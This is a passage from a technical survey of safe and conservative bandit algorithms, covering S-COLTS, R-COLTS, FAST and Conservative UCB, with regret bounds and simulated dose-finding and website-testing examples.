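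4. Find the largest ρ between 0 and 1 for which the mixture x = ρ b_t + (1 − ρ) x_safe passes the confidence test x · μ̂_i + β_t ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ C_i for every i.
5. Play that mixture and observe the reward and the costs.

The mixture is a single action partway between b_t and x_safe, such as an intermediate dose. The learner does not choose randomly between the two, because that would sometimes expose someone to the unsafe action, b_t.

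The earlier example with two features and a limit of 0.5 illustrates the steps. After a hundred plays of (0.36, 0), the learner's estimates are θ̂ = (0.93, 0) and μ̂ = (0.557, 0), with β_t = 1.48. The known safe action is the origin. If the draw is ζ = (2.4, 0.49), the sampled reward vector is (1.88, 0.73) and the sampled cost vector is (−0.39, −0.73), so in the sampled model a large step up and to the right raises the reward and lowers the cost. The preliminary action is b_t = (0.93, 0.36).

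This action is unsafe, with a true expected cost of 0.56. The confidence test puts its worst plausible cost at 1.17, so the learner scales the action by 0.5/1.17 = 0.43 and plays (0.40, 0.15), which has a true cost of 0.24. The draw was still useful because it led the learner to explore the second feature, about which it had no data.

The learner therefore uses the random draw to choose where to explore and goes only as far as the confidence sets allow. As in Safe-LTS, the safety guarantee holds whatever noise the learner uses, a point that Gangrade and Saligrama stress.

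Safe-LTS applies the same test but searches the whole action set for the best action that passes, with one curved constraint for each limit. S-COLTS applies the test only along the line from b_t to x_safe, so the learner has to find just one number. Its main search, in step 3, adds only linear constraints to those that define the action set. If the action set has only flat faces, this search is an ordinary linear program.

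The action set must contain the line segment from x_safe to every other action, but it need not be convex. Gangrade and Saligrama give the example of several treatments, each available at any dose. The actions then lie on rays that meet at zero dose, and S-COLTS can search all of them for the best safe dose. It can't handle treatments that come in only one strength.

### Why one random vector serves for every estimate

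In an ordinary Bayesian model with independent measurement noise, the posteriors for the reward vector and the cost vectors are independent, so sampling from the posterior would mean drawing each vector separately. S-COLTS instead uses the same ζ for all of them, with a plus sign for the reward and a minus sign for the costs. Gangrade and Saligrama call this the coupled noise design. For any given action, the draw either raises the sampled reward and lowers all the sampled costs, or does the reverse.

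The purpose is to give the best safe action x* a good chance of looking attractive. For that, two things must happen in the same draw: x* must satisfy every sampled constraint, and its sampled reward must be at least its true reward. Gangrade and Saligrama call the combination local optimism. As long as the confidence sets are correct, each estimate is wrong about x* by at most β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹}. The noise changes the reward estimate by β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} times u · ζ, the component of ζ along a certain unit vector u, and changes each cost estimate by the same amount in the other direction. Hence

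x* · θ̃_t ≥ x* · θ* + β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} (u · ζ − 1),

x* · μ̃_i ≤ x* · μ*_i − β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} (u · ζ − 1) for every i.

If u · ζ is at least 1, all m + 1 inequalities hold at once. When ζ has length √(3d) and a random direction, this happens with probability at least 0.28, regardless of the dimension or the number of constraints.

If each vector had separate noise, every estimate would need its own favourable draw. Suppose there are nine constraints and all ten estimates are wrong about x* by the full amount that the confidence sets allow. If each draw has a 28% chance of correcting its estimate, all ten succeed about three times in a million. Even with perfect estimates, if x* lies exactly on all nine limits, each draw has only an even chance of erring on the favourable side. All ten do so about one time in a thousand, whereas one shared noise vector would succeed half the time.

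Gangrade and Saligrama checked this using a version of the algorithm without the scaling step, on two-dimensional problems whose safe region is a regular polygon with between 10 and 1,000 sides. As they added constraints, the rate of local optimism hardly changed under coupled noise but fell exponentially under independent noise. They also counted how often the learner chose an action whose reward gap was no larger than its uncertainty, the event the regret proof relies on. Under independent noise, that rate fell roughly twentyfold between 10 and 100 constraints and faster after that.

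This is a failure of the proof more than of the method. In the same polygons, the best value in the sampled model still reached or exceeded the true optimum at a stable rate with independent noise, though less often than with coupled noise. On a problem with nine constraints, again without scaling, independent noise gave about three times the regret of coupled noise but only about two-thirds of the total violation. Independent noise might well have a regret bound without an exponential dependence on the number of constraints, but nobody has proved one.

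Coupling also removes the need for the factor 1 + 2LS/C by which Safe-LTS enlarges its noise. The draw in S-COLTS relaxes the constraints as well as raising the reward, so x* can itself be a candidate for b_t, and the noise size doesn't depend on how tight the constraints are.

### Measuring the margin of the safe action

If the safe action is the origin, its margin is known in advance and equals the smallest limit C_i. The origin satisfies the sampled constraints in every draw, so step 3 always has a solution and the learner can begin immediately.

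If the safe action is an existing treatment, however, the learner knows that it meets the limits but not by how much. When the learner has little data on the treatment, the sampled constraints may wrongly rule it out, and perhaps every other action too. S-COLTS therefore begins by playing x_safe repeatedly to measure its margin.

Take one constraint first. After t plays, let A_t be the average of the observed differences between the limit and the cost. Gangrade and Saligrama put an interval around it with half-width

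h_t = √(4 log(m(1 + log t)/δ) / t),

which is wide enough to hold for all t at once when the noise scale is 1. The learner stops when the lower end of the interval is at least half the upper end:

A_t − h_t ≥ (A_t + h_t)/2, or equivalently A_t ≥ 3h_t.

Since A_t settles near the true margin Γ, this happens when Γ is about 3h_t. Squaring and rearranging gives

t ≈ 36 log(m(1 + log t)/δ) / Γ².

For m = 1, δ = 0.1 and Γ = 0.1, the solution is about 17,000 plays. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises this to about 69,000. The bound printed in the paper has 8 in place of 36 and a slightly different logarithm, which would give about 7,200 plays with the original margin, but that constant doesn't follow from the stopping rule. With several constraints, the learner continues until the interval for each one passes the same test, so the smallest margin usually determines the number of plays.

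These figures depend heavily on the noise. A noise scale of 1 is ten times a margin of 0.1, so a single measurement gives almost no information about the margin. If the noise scale were 0.1, as in the Safe-LTS experiments, and the learner adjusted its intervals to match, about 150 plays would be enough.

At the end of this phase the learner has a lower bound Γ₀ on the margin, which is at least half the true value. It may still have to replay the safe action, because its estimates must be accurate enough for x_safe to satisfy the sampled constraints in any draw. Write

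M_t(x) = (1 + √(3d)) β_t ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}

for the most that a sampled reward or cost of action x can differ from the true one, counting both the estimation error and the added noise. Whenever M_t(x_safe) exceeds Γ₀/3, the learner plays x_safe again. After n plays the width of x_safe is at most 1/√n, so the condition is sure to hold once n reaches 9(1 + √(3d))² β_t²/Γ₀².

That number can be much larger than the first. Γ₀ is about two-thirds of Γ at the stopping time. In two dimensions, with m = 1, δ = 0.1 and Γ = 0.1 as before, the learner needs over 200,000 plays of x_safe in all before it may try anything else. If each of those plays earns 0.5 less than the best safe action, they add over 100,000 to the regret. Smaller noise shortens the wait. With ζ of length 1, which Gangrade and Saligrama recommend in practice, the total is a little under 80,000 plays. In a trial, that would still mean almost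 80,000 patients receiving the existing treatment before anyone receives a new one.

### The regret bound and the factor 1 + Δ/Γ

The theorem assumes that the linear model is correct, that all actions and unknown vectors have length at most 1 and that the noise scale is at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total violation is then zero for every T, and the regret is at most

(1 + Δ/Γ) · Õ(d^(3/2)√T) + (Δ/Γ) · Õ(d²/Γ).

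Δ and Γ are the reward gap and the safety margin of the known safe action, and Õ omits constants and logarithms. The number of constraints affects the bound only through the logarithms. The second term comes from replaying the safe action and hardly grows with T.

The factor in the first term comes from scaling back, and a short calculation shows how when the safe action is the origin. The preliminary action b_t satisfies the sampled constraints, so its worst plausible cost exceeds any limit by at most M_t(b_t). Since costs scale with the length of the action, the mixture passes the test if

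ρ = Γ/(Γ + M_t(b_t)).

With M_t(b_t) = 0.25, the learner can go at least half the way to b_t if Γ = 0.25, but the formula guarantees only a sixth of the way if Γ = 0.05. Now suppose that the draw was a good one, so that the reward gap of b_t is at most M_t(b_t). The regret of the action that the learner plays is ρ times the gap of b_t plus (1 − ρ) times Δ. The first part is at most ρM_t(b_t), which equals M_t(x_t), because x_t = ρb_t. The formula for ρ implies that 1 − ρ is at most M_t(x_t)/Γ. The regret in that round is therefore at most

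(1 + Δ/Γ) M_t(x_t),

and the sum of M_t(x_t) over T rounds is of order d^(3/2)√T, because the widths of the chosen actions can't stay large.

The proof handles bad draws by comparing each bad round with the last good one, which is rarely far in the past because at least about 28% of draws are good. The sampled constraints change every round and may now exclude the action that looked best in that good round. The proof therefore moves that action towards x_safe, the known safe action that the algorithm also uses, until it satisfies the new constraints.

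If the safe action has a reward gap of 0.5, the factor 1 + Δ/Γ is 3 for a margin of 0.25 and 11 for a margin of 0.05. The first term grows like √T, so the time needed to bring the bound on average regret down to a given level grows with the square of this factor. That time is about 13 times as long with the smaller margin.

A small margin matters less if the safe action is already good. With a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.05, the factor is again 3. But the second term of the bound is proportional to Δ/Γ², which is 40 for this action and only 8 for the one with a gap of 0.5 and a margin of 0.25. In a short trial, a mediocre treatment with a large margin may therefore be a better starting point than a good one close to the limit, though in a long trial the two are about equal by this measure.

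Some of this regret is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that a learner forbidden to violate the constraint must incur regret of order Δ/Γ², which is the same dependence on the safe action as in the second term. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* shows that, even when the corners of the action set differ clearly in value, not knowing the constraints can force a learner to incur either regret or violations of order √T. S-COLTS allows no violations, so its regret on those problems must be of order √T.

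Safe-LTS builds a worst-case version of this factor into its noise, but S-COLTS uses the factor only in its analysis. If b_t passes the confidence test unchanged, the learner plays it and loses nothing to scaling in that round.

### A comparison with Safe-LTS

Gangrade and Saligrama tested the two algorithms on a simulated problem with nine features and nine constraints. The nine cost vectors are the rows of a published network matrix, each scaled to length 1. About 60% of the matrix's entries are non-zero. Each feature of an action lies between 0 and 1/3, the reward is proportional to the sum of the features, and every expected cost must be at most 0.27. They ran each algorithm 100 times for 50,000 rounds per run, with δ = 0.1.

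Neither algorithm violated a constraint in any run. With δ = 0.1, the theory allows violations in about ten runs out of a hundred, so the confidence sets were wider than this problem required. Gangrade and Saligrama suggest that a user could choose a larger δ and gain a little reward, although results on one problem are weak evidence for relaxing a safety parameter.

S-COLTS had slightly lower median regret. Gangrade and Saligrama think this may be because solving the sampled problem picks better directions to explore. The difference in speed was clearer. On an ordinary laptop, all the runs took 18.7 minutes with S-COLTS and 96.7 minutes with Safe-LTS, about 5.2 times as long. They expect S-COLTS's speed advantage to grow with the number of constraints, but note that a user could merge the curved constraints of Safe-LTS into one, which might reduce this advantage.

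Both algorithms used much less noise than their proofs require. In S-COLTS, ζ had length 0.5 instead of √27 ≈ 5.2. A vector that short can't have a component of 1 in any direction, so the argument for local optimism doesn't apply and the theorem gives no regret bound for the tested version, though the safety guarantee still holds. In pilot runs without scaling, noise of this size was enough for the learner to choose suitably uncertain or nearly optimal actions almost all the time. But Hamidi and Bayati's examples show that small noise can fail badly in unconstrained problems.

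The known safe action in this experiment was the origin, with a margin of 0.27 on every constraint. The learner therefore never had to measure the margin or replay the safe action, so the results do not show how S-COLTS performs when it must do so for thousands of rounds.

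## Learning without a known safe action

A learner with no known safe action can guarantee only soft enforcement, because its first choice may break the limit. Unlike Safe-LTS and S-COLTS, the algorithms for this case allow any action that might still be safe and stop using it once the data show that it is unsafe.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies the problem for a few separate arms, such as fixed doses of a drug. Each arm has an average reward and a side-effect rate, and the rate must not exceed C. The paper defines the regret in each round as the chosen arm's reward gap or the amount by which its side-effect rate exceeds C, whichever is larger, so a high reward never makes up for an unsafe arm.

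### Why a single cost draw fails

As the earlier examples showed, a single draw of the costs can admit unsafe actions. It can also keep excluding the best safe arm. The learner could draw a side-effect rate for each arm from its posterior, admit the arms whose draw is at most C, and choose among them by ordinary Thompson sampling. After N plays and S side effects, an arm's posterior is Beta(S + 1, N − S + 1).

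Chen and colleagues argue that this cannot achieve sublinear regret. Suppose the best safe arm has a side-effect rate of 0.5 and the limit is also 0.5. The posterior's standard deviation is about 0.05 after 100 plays and 0.005 after 10,000, but the posterior is centred close to the limit in both cases. The draw therefore exceeds the limit, and the learner excludes its best arm, in about half of all rounds, however much data it has. Sampling works for rewards because the learner compares the draws with each other, and the best arm almost always has the highest draw once the posteriors are narrow. A sampled side-effect rate is compared with a fixed limit, so a narrower posterior doesn't help if the true rate equals that limit.

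They simulated this with three arms. Each arm's average reward equalled its side-effect rate, and the values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. When the limit C is 0.5, a learner that excludes the second arm usually plays the first instead and loses 0.2 in average reward. If this happens in half of all rounds, the loss over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000, and regret grew linearly in the simulation. With a higher limit, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was roughly proportional to 1/g², where g is the distance between the best arm's side-effect rate and the limit.

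Chen and colleagues also tried accepting draws slightly above the limit, with a slack proportional to the posterior's standard deviation. Too much slack made regret linear again. They call the result preliminary, but it suggests that the slack needs careful tuning.

### Posterior quantiles as safety indices

They replace the random draw with a low quantile of the posterior. In round t, the learner computes a rate L for each arm such that only a small share δ_t of the posterior probability lies below L. It admits the arm if L ≤ C. It then draws a reward for each admitted arm and plays the one with the highest draw. δ_t shrinks over time, for example as 1/(t + 1).

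In round 1000, δ_t is about 0.001. An arm with 50 side effects in 100 plays then has L ≈ 0.35, so it passes a limit of 0.5. An arm with a true rate of 0.6 also passes at first, because every arm is allowed until its L rises above the limit. At this δ_t, that takes about 230 plays.

Posterior quantiles normally depend on the prior. Chen and colleagues shift the posterior slightly, to Beta(S, N − S + 1). By a standard identity, L is then the side-effect rate for which the probability of S or more side effects in N plays is δ_t. L is therefore also a frequentist confidence bound, and the regret theorem holds for any fixed side-effect rates.

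Ignoring lower-order terms, the theorem limits the expected number of plays of an arm with reward gap Δ and excess rate e to

log T/(2Δ²) or 3 log T/(4e²),

whichever is smaller. An arm that is both unsafe and unrewarding drops out at the faster of the two speeds. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with low regret on every such problem can improve on this by more than a small constant factor.

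They tested three variants. One uses confidence bounds for both rewards and safety, another combines Thompson sampling for rewards with a confidence bound for safety, and the last combines Thompson sampling with the posterior quantile. The simulated patients followed the results of a real trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis:

| Dose (mg) | Response rate | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
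| 25 | 0.340 | 0.259 |
| 75 | 0.469 | 0.184 |
| 150 | 0.465 | 0.209 |
| 300 | 0.537 | 0.293 |

With a limit of 0.21 on the infection rate, 75 mg is the best safe dose, and 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe. Over 500 runs of 50,000 patients each, the variants with Thompson sampling did better than the one with only confidence bounds, and the variant with the posterior quantile did best. The simulated outcomes were all yes-or-no, which suits beta posteriors and may have favoured the Bayesian methods.

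All three stayed well within the theoretical bounds. For the confidence-bound variants, the leading term of the bound allows about 880 unsafe doses in 50,000. Lowering the limit to 0.19 makes the 150 mg dose, at 0.209, slightly unsafe. The same term then rises to about 10,000, because such a small difference takes a very long time to detect. Each of those doses exceeds the limit only slightly, so the corresponding term for total violation rises only about fourfold, from roughly 60 to 240.

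The tests used δ_t = 1/(t + 1), but the proof requires a smaller value. When Chen and colleagues compared the two on a simpler problem, the algorithm took longer to rule out unsafe arms with the smaller value. The larger value did better on average but had rare, very bad runs, including one with a regret of about 2,100.

Another experiment included the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, which starts from a known safe arm but limits only the average cost of a randomised choice. When the best policy was a single safe arm, this method played unsafe arms at least 8,000 times in 50,000 rounds, compared with about 550 for the confidence-bound variant. A method that strictly limits the average cost can therefore expose more people to unsafe treatments than one that applies a soft limit in every round.

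### E-COLTS: forced exploration

In a linear bandit with a continuous range of actions, the learner can't compute a separate quantile for each action. Gangrade and Saligrama give two soft-enforcement versions of S-COLTS for this case, E-COLTS ("exploratory") and R-COLTS ("resampling"). Both keep the coupled noise but play the preliminary action b_t without scaling it.

As in S-COLTS, b_t can exceed a limit by at most M_t(b_t). Over T rounds these terms add up to order d^(3/2)√T, which bounds the total violation.

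Bounding the regret is harder. Without a known safe action, the sampled constraints may rule out every action, and the proof for S-COLTS also needs a safe action to compare choices made in different rounds. E-COLTS addresses both problems by exploring. In round t, the learner plays the next action in a cycle through a fixed set of well-separated actions if it has made fewer than (1 + √(3d)) β_t √(dt) exploratory plays so far, or if the sampled constraints have no solution. Otherwise it plays b_t.

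The method relies on a Slater condition: some action must have a positive safety margin, though the learner needn't know which. The number of exploratory plays grows like √t, so the widths of all actions shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/4). After a number of rounds of order 1/Γ⁴, an action with margin Γ satisfies the sampled constraints in every draw and can take the place of the known safe action in the proof. With high probability, the total violation is Õ(d^(3/2)√T), and the regret is at most the smallest value of

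(1 + Δ/Γ) · Õ(d^(3/2)√T) + Õ(d³/Γ⁴)

over all actions with a positive margin, leaving out a factor for the shape of the action set. S-COLTS must use the Δ and Γ of the safe action it was given, but this bound adapts to the best action in the set. The second term is much worse, though. Halving the margin multiplies it by 16, compared with 4 for S-COLTS, which studies its safe action directly.

The exploratory actions may be unsafe, and the rule can require many of them. On the earlier test problem with nine features and nine constraints, it would require roughly 20,000 exploratory plays in 50,000 rounds. Gangrade and Saligrama expect that in practice the learner can limit exploration to rounds where the sampled constraints have no solution, but they have not proved this.

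### R-COLTS: repeated draws

R-COLTS replaces exploration with more sampling. In each round the learner draws

I_t = 1 + ⌈4 log(t(t + 1)/δ)⌉

noise vectors and solves the sampled problem for each. It keeps the draw whose best action has the highest sampled reward and plays that action. If none of the sampled problems has a solution, it repeats its previous action.

As in S-COLTS, each draw has at least a 28% chance of being optimistic about the best safe action x*, in which case its highest sampled reward is at least x* · θ*. The learner keeps the draw with the highest value, so it needs only one optimistic draw. The chance that none is optimistic is at most 72% with one draw, 4% with ten and less than one in a billion with 66, the number used in round 1000 when δ = 0.1. Over all rounds, the chance that any round has no optimistic draw is at most δ.

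The effect is close to that of an upper confidence bound. For a single action with Gaussian uncertainty, the highest of 66 reward draws is on average about 2.35 standard deviations above the mean, near the 99th percentile. The lowest of 66 cost draws is near the 1st percentile, a low quantile like the one Chen and colleagues compute for each arm. R-COLTS doesn't have to compute these quantiles for each action, because it searches the whole action set when it solves each sampled problem.

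Once the kept draw is optimistic,

x* · θ* ≤ x_t · θ̃_t ≤ x_t · θ* + M_t(x_t).

The regret and the violation in round t are therefore each at most M_t(x_t). Both totals are Õ(d^(3/2)√T), with no dependence on any safety margin. These bounds require only that some safe action exists, even if it lies exactly on the limit, where the regret bound for E-COLTS fails. The result also extends to problems in which each patient has different features.

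The closest earlier algorithm, DOSS, computes the optimistic choice exactly. It picks the action with the highest plausible reward among those that are safe for at least one plausible set of costs. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* proves a bound of order d√T on both its regret and its total violation, which is a factor of √d smaller than the R-COLTS bound. But the exact computation is NP-hard, and the usual relaxation is as slow as it is for ROFUL, whereas R-COLTS solves only 66 optimisation problems in round 1000.

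### The √T lower bound

No algorithm can keep both regret and total violation below order √T on every problem. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* proves this with a single dose x between 0 and 1. The reward is x, and the expected cost, ax, must not exceed 0.25. The learner doesn't know whether a is (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2.

With T = 10,000 and κ = 0.01, the best dose is 0.505 if a = 0.495 and 0.495 if a = 0.505. At a dose of 0.5, the expected costs in the two cases differ by only 0.005. With a noise scale of 1, the average of all 10,000 measurements has a standard error of 0.01, so the learner can't reliably tell the cases apart. If it always plays 0.5, it loses about 50 in total reward in the first case and accumulates a violation of 25 in the second. A larger dose increases the violation in the second case, and a smaller dose increases the lost reward in the first. With κ = 1/√T,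 this trade-off gives a loss of order √T for any T.

The corners of the known action set, 0 and 1, are both clearly bad, so a learner that knew the constraint could keep its regret to order log² T. The difficulty is locating the edge of the safe set, a problem that doesn't arise with a fixed list of arms.

When the action set has flat faces, DOSS keeps regret to order log² T under mild conditions, and only total violation grows like √T. If violations below some fixed tolerance don't count, total violation also falls to order log² T.

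### How much violation occurs in practice?

Gangrade and Saligrama tested R-COLTS with zero, one and two redraws on the problem with nine features and nine constraints, running each version 100 times for 50,000 rounds. The version with no redraws is the same as E-COLTS without forced exploration. As in their tests of S-COLTS, the noise was small and the sampled problem always had a solution.

With no redraws, the median regret was about 600 and the total violation was about 3,300. The violation averaged 0.066 per round, about a quarter of the limit of 0.27. The low regret partly reflects these violations, because an action over the limit can earn more than the best safe action. One redraw reduced regret considerably and raised the violation slightly, and a second had a smaller effect. These changes are in the expected direction, because keeping the highest-valued draw favours draws that relax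 the constraints. Even two redraws give far fewer draws than the theorem requires, which is almost a hundred per round by the end of the run.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, defend soft enforcement on practical grounds. A patient's response to a drug is continuous, so a dose slightly over the limit has almost the same effect as one slightly under it. The limit also applies only to an average, and some patients will have bad reactions even to a safe dose. These are good reasons to tolerate small violations, but they don't justify an average excess of a quarter of the limit or a large overdose in an early round.

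The learner is most likely to take an unsafe action in the early rounds. In the worked example for Safe-LTS, with μ* = (0.6, 0) and C = 0.5, R-COLTS has no data in the first round and takes a step of length 1 in a random direction. That step breaks the limit nearly one time in five, whereas the much shorter first step of Safe-LTS is always safe.

### Searching for a safe action first

A learner can instead look for a safe action before it tries to earn any reward, then switch to a method such as S-COLTS. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) studies the simpler question of whether a safe action exists. If the best available margin is Γ, its test needs about d²/Γ² measurements, and any reliable test needs at least order d/Γ² in the worst case. The lower bound uses a list of arms of which at most one is safe. The others all break the limit by a tiny amount,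 so the learner has to try each of them many times before concluding that no arm is safe.

*Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a search that also returns a safe action. Its algorithm, FAST, estimates the constraints and adds a coupled random perturbation, as S-COLTS does. Without using rewards, it then finds each action's smallest sampled margin across the constraints and plays the action for which this margin is largest.

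Let Γ* be the largest safety margin of any action, which is negative if every action breaks some limit. FAST stops after Õ(d³/(ε²Γ*²)) rounds, having either correctly detected that no safe action exists or found one with a margin of at least (1 − ε)Γ*. With ε = 1/2, S-COLTS would start from an action with at least half the largest margin.

The search incurs a total violation of Õ(d³/|Γ*|), which doesn't grow with T. With high probability, a hard-enforcement method that starts from the resulting action adds no more violation. The combined regret is Õ(d^(3/2)√T/Γ*). In the long run, this combined approach has a much stronger safety guarantee than R-COLTS, whose violation bound keeps growing, but the combined approach's regret bound depends on the margin.

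The search is worthwhile only if the horizon is long enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its violation bound of d³/Γ* is smaller than R-COLTS's bound of d^(3/2)√T only when T exceeds d³/Γ*². With ten features and a best margin of 0.1, T must exceed 100,000 rounds. The search's violations also all fall on the people treated before it ends.

Finding a safe action is easier than finding the best one. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu, ICML 2026) shows that identifying the exactly optimal safe policy is statistically unstable when the constraints are unknown. In the single-dose example, for instance, the best dose lies on the limit, so any change in the cost coefficient moves it, and no finite number of noisy measurements determines it exactly. Das and colleagues therefore look for a safe policy whose reward is within ε of the best. They prove lower bounds on the number of measurements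 this takes, and their algorithm, PRUNE, uses estimates of those bounds to decide how often to sample each arm. The number of measurements PRUNE needs matches the bounds asymptotically.

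## Conservative bandits: exploring on a budget earned by the baseline

Some organisations can't say which new actions would be safe, but they know what their current policy, the baseline, earns. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) turns that knowledge into a safety constraint. Its example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. The constraint applies to the reward itself, not to a separate cost. The learner may try any action as long as its total reward stays close enough to what the baseline would have earned.

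### How baseline plays build a budget

Let b be the baseline's expected reward per round and r(a) the expected reward of action a. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

r(a_1) + … + r(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) b t,

where α is the largest share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. A baseline play adds αb to the budget, and any other action adds r(a) − (1 − α)b, which is negative if the action is poor.

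With b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget. If expected rewards are never negative, a trial of an unknown arm reduces the budget by at most 0.45, so the learner needs nine baseline plays before its first trial. After ten rounds, its total expected reward is at least 4.5, exactly 90% of the baseline's 5.

The obvious strategy, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the baseline until the learner has saved enough reward to cover the worst regret an ordinary bandit algorithm could incur over the whole horizon. If that regret is 200 and each baseline play saves 0.05, the learner must play the baseline 200/0.05 = 4,000 times before it tries anything else. This is wasteful because most of the losses it prepares for never happen.

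Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses the budget as it accumulates. In each round, the learner computes a confidence interval for every arm and proposes the arm with the highest upper end. It then computes the lowest plausible budget after that play, valuing each past play and the proposed one at the lower end of its arm's interval, or at zero if the lower end is negative. If this budget is at least zero, the learner plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline. The constraint holds in every round if all the intervals are correct, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

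Suppose there is one alternative arm with an expected reward of 0.6, the noise scale is 1, δ is 0.05 and the observed average is always 0.6. After n trials, the half-width of the arm's interval is √(2 log(n³/δ)/n). The lower end stays at zero for about the first 92 trials, and each of these requires nine baseline plays. After that the lower end rises, which also raises the value credited to all the earlier trials, so baseline plays become rarer. The last one comes after roughly 650 trials, when the learner has played the baseline about 1,465 times. None of these plays was necessary, because the new arm was better than the baseline and every trial added 0.15 to the true budget, but the learner couldn't prove that.

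### The price of the constraint

With K alternative arms, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(KT) + K/(αb),

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the usual regret without a constraint, and the second is the price of staying near the baseline. BudgetFirst multiplies the two effects instead of adding them, which gives √(KT)/(αb).

The second term comes from considering the last round in which the learner played the baseline. The test failed in that round, so the total savings from earlier baseline plays, αb each, were smaller than the apparent losses on the other arms. An arm played n times adds at most about n((1 − α)b − r) + √(nL) to these losses, where r is its expected reward and L is a logarithmic factor. The learner also stops proposing an arm with reward gap Δ after about 4L/Δ² plays, so the apparent losses are bounded, and therefore so is the number of baseline plays.

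In a more detailed version of the bound, the conservative constraint adds regret for each arm in proportion to Δ_0/max(Δ_i, Δ_0 − Δ_i), where Δ_0 is the baseline's reward gap and Δ_i is the arm's. With Δ_0 = 0.1, an arm with a gap of 0.5 adds a tenth as much as one with a gap of 0.05. The constraint therefore adds little regret if the baseline is already good and the alternatives are clearly bad or clearly better.

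Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any learner that meets the constraint, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least about

max{K/(51.5αb), √(KT)/7.2}.

The argument uses a problem in which every alternative is slightly worse than the baseline. The learner may lose at most αbT on these arms in total, which can be too little to find out whether one of them is slightly better. With four alternatives, b = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound's constraint term exceeds its term for unconstrained learning only when α is below about 0.6%. At the company's 10%, the lower bound doesn't show that the constraint adds any regret.

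The lower bound holds even if the learner has to meet the constraint only in the last round. Requiring it in every round therefore raises the worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor, but it can make a clear difference in practice. In simulations with four alternatives, an earlier algorithm that met the constraint only at the end had low regret because it explored immediately, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds. If the learner doesn't know b, it can estimate b as it goes, which changes the bound by only a small constant.

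### CLUCB: a budget for linear bandits

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to linear rewards whose features change from round to round, for example with each visitor to a website. The baseline is now a policy that earns a known expected reward b_t in round t. Their algorithm, CLUCB, proposes the action with the highest upper confidence bound and then tests the budget with a single worst case for all its own choices together. If z is the sum of the feature vectors of those choices, including the proposed one, their total expected reward is at least

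θ̂_t · z − β_t ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}

whenever the confidence ellipsoid contains θ*. The learner adds the known rewards from its baseline plays and checks that the sum is at least (1 − α)(b_1 + … + b_t).

CLUCB plays the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Let b_min be the lowest reward the baseline earns in any round and Δ_min its smallest reward gap. After n of its own choices, the learner's worst-case shortfall is at most about

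c√n − (Δ_min + αb_min)n,

where c is of order d. The uncertainty grows like √n, but the advantage over the constraint grows like n, so the shortfall never exceeds c²/(4(Δ_min + αb_min)). Each baseline play makes up at least αb_min of it. The number of baseline plays is therefore at most of order d²/(αb_min(αb_min + Δ_min)), up to logarithms that don't involve T. This holds for a fixed failure probability δ. If δ is 1/T, as is common, the count grows slowly with T after all.

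The constants in this proof are so large that, for d = 4, δ = 0.001, αb_min = 0.05 and Δ_min = 0.1, with the remaining constants set to 1, the bound permits about 130 million baseline plays. In a simulation with four features and 100 actions, CLUCB had finished its opening run of baseline plays and was approaching the performance of ordinary linear UCB within 40,000 rounds. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while ordinary linear UCB broke it in a substantial share of them, especially when α was small.

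When the baseline's rewards are unknown, the learner can cancel part of the uncertainty, because both sides of the constraint contain the same unknown reward in any round where it played the baseline. Subtracting leaves a share α of that reward on the learner's side. The learner then needs a lower bound on the reward from its own choices plus α times the reward from its baseline plays, and an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned in the other rounds. It also uses data from baseline plays to estimate θ*. The regret still grows like √T, but the constant term is now proportional to 1/(αb_min)² and no longer shrinks when the baseline has a large reward gap. With the numbers above, that factor is three times as large.

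### Tighter tests of the budget

The example with one alternative arm suggests that most baseline plays come from the test, not the constraint. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this in a simulation where one version of Conservative UCB had access to its true budget. That version's regret was almost the same as unconstrained UCB's, while the ordinary version's was much higher.

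They fix this by counting the rewards the learner has received. These differ from the expected rewards only by noise, which adds up to at most about √(2nL) over n plays, where L is again a logarithmic factor. This bound doesn't require estimating θ*, so the allowance for noise doesn't depend on the number of features. The learner needs the confidence set only for the action it is about to take.

With d = 10, δ = 0.05, a noise scale of 1 and a thousand plays of an action of length 1, CLUCB subtracts about 346 from the estimated total, while the new test subtracts about 201. If each baseline play adds 0.05, it takes 2,900 baseline plays to make up the difference.

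They also change the rule so that when the learner's first choice fails the test, it plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound among those that pass, rather than going straight to the baseline. Such an action may add to the budget and provide new information.

In a problem with ten arms and α = 0.05, the new test alone cut regret by 43%, the new choice of action by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. This problem showed the smallest improvement of the 70 that Garcelon and colleagues generated, which makes the result more convincing. They also reported the least favourable case for a linear problem with 100 features, where almost all of the 38% improvement came from the choice of action. The new regret bound has the same order as the old one, so the evidence for these changes is mainly empirical.

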